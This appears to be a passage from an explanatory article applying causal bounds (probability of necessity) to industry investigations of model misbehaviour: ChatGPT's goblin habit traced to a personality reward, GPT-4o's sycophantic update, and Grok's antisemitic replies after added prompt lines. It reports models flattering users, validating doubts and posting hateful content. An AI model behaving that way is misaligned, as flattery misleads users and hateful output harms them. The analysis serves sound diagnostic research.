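This is the share of flattering models trained with the new reward that would not have flattered if their runs had used the old one. Nobody can observe Y(0) for those runs, but a randomised experiment limits what the share can be. Write x for a run with the new reward, x′ for a run without it, y for a flattering model and y′ for one that doesn't flatter. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, give these bounds:

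max[0, P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y|x), P(y′|x′)] / P(y|x)

In the first section's experiment, 60% of runs with the new reward produced a flattering model, compared with 40% of runs without it. The reward could therefore have caused the flattery in anywhere from 20% to 60% of runs. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that a model that was flattering after training with the reward would not have been flattering without it. Dividing 20% and 60% by the 60% of runs that produced a flattering model with the reward puts PN between 33% and 100%. More runs would give more precise estimates of the two rates but would not narrow this range.

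The lower bound on PN rises with the size of the effect. If the reward more than doubles the rate of flattery, PN must exceed 50%. Courts have often used a doubled risk as the criterion for legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl point out that, if there is no confounding, this is a cautious reading of "more probable than not".

PN equals the lower bound,

(P(y|x) − P(y|x′)) / P(y|x)

if two conditions hold. One is exogeneity, which means that there is no confounding, as when a coin toss assigns the reward. The other is monotonicity, which means that the reward never prevents flattery in a run that would otherwise have produced it. Monotonicity is often reasonable for a poison. It is harder to believe for training runs, because a changed reward alters every later update, and a run close to the borderline could end up on either side of it. For training, the formula is therefore usually safer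 as a minimum than as an estimate.

Past records can mislead even more. In the first section's 100 confounded runs, 52% of models trained with the new reward flattered, compared with 28% of the others, and the formula gives a PN of 46%. An experiment would have found 40% under either reward. Tian and Pearl show how to combine the two kinds of data. If monotonicity holds,

PN = [P(y) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / P(x, y) = (0.40 − 0.40) / 0.26 = 0

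Without monotonicity, the same data allow any value from 0 to 92%, because the reward might have made some runs flattering and an equal number honest. Knowing which runs included the new conversation data lowers the maximum to 69%. Extra information of this kind rarely determines the exact value. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* finds that even ideal data on the steps between cause and outcome may narrow the bounds only modestly.

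Researchers disagree about how closely the comparison group should resemble the case in question. The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark suggested using only people who share the plaintiff's characteristics. Tian and Pearl object that, taken to the extreme, this would reduce PN to zero or one. A developer can get much closer to that extreme with a training run than is possible with a patient, because the developer can repeat the run with the same seed and change only the reward.

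### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

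The timing suggests that the new model was responsible, but the counts came from real conversations, so a surge of interest in fantasy games could have raised them without any change in the model. GPT-5.1 also differed from its predecessor in many ways, and the timing doesn't establish which difference mattered. Giving both models the same prompts would rule out a change in what users asked about, although the result may then depend on the prompts chosen. For example, on one prompt in a small outside test, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, GPT-5.2 was the most likely to mention goblins, ahead of the later models in which OpenAI noticed the habit growing.

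With GPT-5.4, the creatures became more common still, and OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This setting gave the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, telling it to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response, relative to other responses, was therefore

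(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasons that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. The concentration points to something about the Nerdy setting, but that could be the prompt itself, what the model learned in training under that prompt, or the kind of person who chooses the setting. We can't put the ratio into the formula for PN, as 1 − 1/78, and conclude that the setting was necessary for 99% of the goblins in Nerdy responses, because users chose the setting themselves and so exogeneity fails. Their interests seem unlikely to account for a 78-fold difference, but the playful prompt might account for most of it, as OpenAI partly accepts. Running the same questions with and without the prompt, on this model and on one from before the Nerdy training, would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training.

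OpenAI next looked at reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This is the best evidence in the case that training encouraged the habit. Comparing responses to the same task rules out differences in topic. However, the percentage reflects only the direction of the preference in each dataset, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The reward may also have favoured playful writing in general, which often included goblins, rather than goblins in particular. Either would have made goblins more frequent, but if the reward favours playfulness, penalising one word may only encourage another. Replacing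 "goblin" with an ordinary word in saved responses and scoring them again would test this without any training.

A reward can't strengthen a word that the model never writes, so the audit better explains how the habit grew than how it started. OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the goblin mentions occurred without that prompt. To find out whether the style was transferring, the company tracked how often the model mentioned goblins with and without the prompt as training progressed. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI says this "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

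Transfer would produce this pattern. If training adds the same amount to a rare word's log-odds in every context, the word's frequency rises by about the same factor in each, perhaps from 1% to 2% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.02% without it. But a second reward that favoured creatures in every context would also produce the pattern, as would a batch of fine-tuning data full of them. A hidden common cause typically produces parallel rises like these. Time order gives only limited help in general, and it gives none here because neither series rose first.

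How far a habit learned under one prompt spreads to others varies a great deal. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on responses that always contained the word "goblin", using a different system prompt for each model. The habit spread widely to other prompts after training under "You are a helpful assistant", but stayed largely with the training prompt under some of the others. Across 120 models and four behaviours, habits tended to spread less when the training prompt produced internal activations further from those of the model's default prompt (average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

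The transfer OpenAI proposes is therefore possible but not automatic, and it may be less likely to start from a distinctive character such as Nerdy than from a bland assistant prompt. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning to train the goblin habit, so they don't show how far a reward would spread it. Earlier training under the default prompt also made later habits spread more widely, so GPT-5.4's long training history may have made the transfer more likely.

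OpenAI describes a second route, through data. Playful responses earn high rewards and some of them mention goblins, so the model learns to mention goblins more often. Some of its responses then become fine-tuning data, which strengthens the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This shows that the model could have learned the habit from the data, but not how much it did, or whether the creatures were there because of the Nerdy reward. An earlier model that had the habit for another reason would also have produced data containing them.

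### Removing the setting and removing the reward

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words in GPT-5.4's responses became less common. This intervention changed the prompts users could select, not the training. If the earlier percentages still held, Nerdy responses contained 66.7 of every 100 goblin mentions. At the ordinary rate, they would have contained only about 0.9, so removing the setting should cut the total by about 66%, even with the same weights. The fall supports the view that the setting produced many of the goblin mentions in use, but it would have happened whether the model had learned the habit from the Nerdy reward or was following a playful prompt.

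GPT-5.5 provides more evidence about training. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy setting with this model, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did. The Nerdy prompt can't have produced them directly, so something in training had probably made the habit more general. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI identified the cause, which is consistent with the reward explanation. But the timing is equally consistent with the model learning the words from its fine-tuning data, and a new model also differs from the previous one in many other ways. OpenAI then instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention creatures unless they were relevant. An instruction like this can suppress a habit whatever its source, so whether it works is little evidence of where the habit came from.

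For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and also filtered creature words out of the data. Doing both was a sensible way to get rid of the goblins, but it combined two treatments, so if a later model lacked the habit, we couldn't tell which change had helped. The post reports no pair of training runs that differed only in whether they included the Nerdy reward.

The reward is still the most likely explanation for much of the habit, because it directly favoured the words and OpenAI found the clearest preference there. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the reward was the "root cause". Nobody has measured how often GPT-5.5 would mention goblins if it had been trained without that reward, so even the lower bound on the probability of necessity is unknown.

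### Several changes at once in GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had faced a behaviour with more possible causes. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a statement the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on 30 April. Two days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a broader explanation.

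The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" in the model's flattery when combined with the others. The company believed that together they had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

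OpenAI normally tests such changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Those tests provide little evidence about what caused the flattery, because the company had no evaluation that specifically tracked flattery before release. They also couldn't have detected an effect that appears only when changes are combined, like the effect of the advice columns and the new reward in the first section.

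OpenAI first reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, then restored the previous version of the model. The rollback is good evidence that the update as a whole contained the cause, since it changed the model for the same population of users within about a day. But it removed every change at once. To divide the effect among three changes, OpenAI would have to train models with all eight combinations, which takes 40 runs at five seeds each. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, so it would have to test only a small selection and assume that the more complicated interactions don't matter.

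The post reports no separate test of the feedback reward or any other suspected cause. Memory, which is one of them, would have been easy to test, because it supplies information while the model is in use and developers can switch it off without retraining. OpenAI says that memory makes flattery worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase. OpenAI is appropriately cautious, and its account of several causes acting together is more a hypothesis than a finding.

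### Prompt lines in Grok

xAI's investigation of its chatbot Grok had the advantage that the main suspect was text in the prompt. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X. The company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that a code change at about 11 p.m. the night before had added a set of outdated instructions to the prompt.

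To find the responsible lines, xAI "conducted multiple ablations and experiments to pinpoint the main culprits". Ablation here means removing text from the prompt. It is unclear from this wording whether staff removed lines one at a time, in groups or both. xAI named three instructions to Grok: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

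This is a more direct test than either of OpenAI's, because staff can keep the model and the posts the same and change only the suspected text. According to the copy of the statement on the Dutch page *groks instructies*, xAI also deleted the added instructions and simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, to confirm that the problem was gone. xAI published no rates for these tests, so outsiders can't tell whether each line had a large effect or whether the three lines worked only in combination.

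Removing one line at a time would miss a case in which either of two lines was enough to cause the behaviour. The added text contained 11 instructions, so there are 2,048 possible combinations. Retraining a model that many times is infeasible, but testing each version of the prompt with 100 replies takes only about 200,000 replies in total.

Another instruction in the prompt was also a possible cause. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The added lines might have produced the replies only in combination with this instruction. xAI's statement includes no result with this instruction removed and the added lines left in place.

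xAI also described the root cause as independent of the underlying language model. The ablations can't support that. They show that certain lines changed what this model wrote, but another model might have read the same lines and refused to praise Hitler.

### From cheap tests to decisive ones

An investigator with limited computing time can use the cheaper tests to shorten the list of suspects before retraining anything:

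1. Give the same fixed prompts to earlier versions of the model and to saved checkpoints. This shows roughly when the behaviour appeared and removes any change in what users ask. Everything else that changed at the same time remains a suspect.
2. Vary the system prompt, memory and other inputs, separately and in groups. If the behaviour disappears, the developer has found a cause that is easy to remove, though the weights may still contain the habit.
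3. Examine the rewards and the data without training. Score saved responses again after changing only the suspicious feature, search the fine-tuning data for it, and use attribution scores to decide which documents to test.
4. Return to a checkpoint from before the behaviour increased and repeat a short stretch of training with and without the leading suspect, using several seeds. A placebo reward or replacement text keeps the amount of training equal. A slow effect may not appear in so short a stretch.
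5. Repeat the whole training stage with each combination of the remaining suspects, again with several seeds.

For the goblins, the last step would be to compare four kinds of training run, combining the Nerdy reward or its absence with fine-tuning data that does or doesn't contain creature words. The comparison would mainly measure how often the finished model mentions creatures without the Nerdy prompt. If removing either the reward or the creature words alone eliminates the habit, both were necessary. If the habit disappears only when both are removed, either was sufficient. The filtered data should be the same with and without the reward, because otherwise the reward could still affect the habit through responses the model contributes to its own later training.

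The larger the effect, the more such an experiment reveals about the model that users complained about. Suppose that, over many runs, 95% of models trained with the reward have the habit, compared with 5% of those trained without it. If a model was trained with the reward and has the habit, the probability that the reward was necessary for the habit is then between 95% and 100%, a range narrow enough for most people. With rates of 60% and 40%, the experiment would measure the average effect just as well, but this probability could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.
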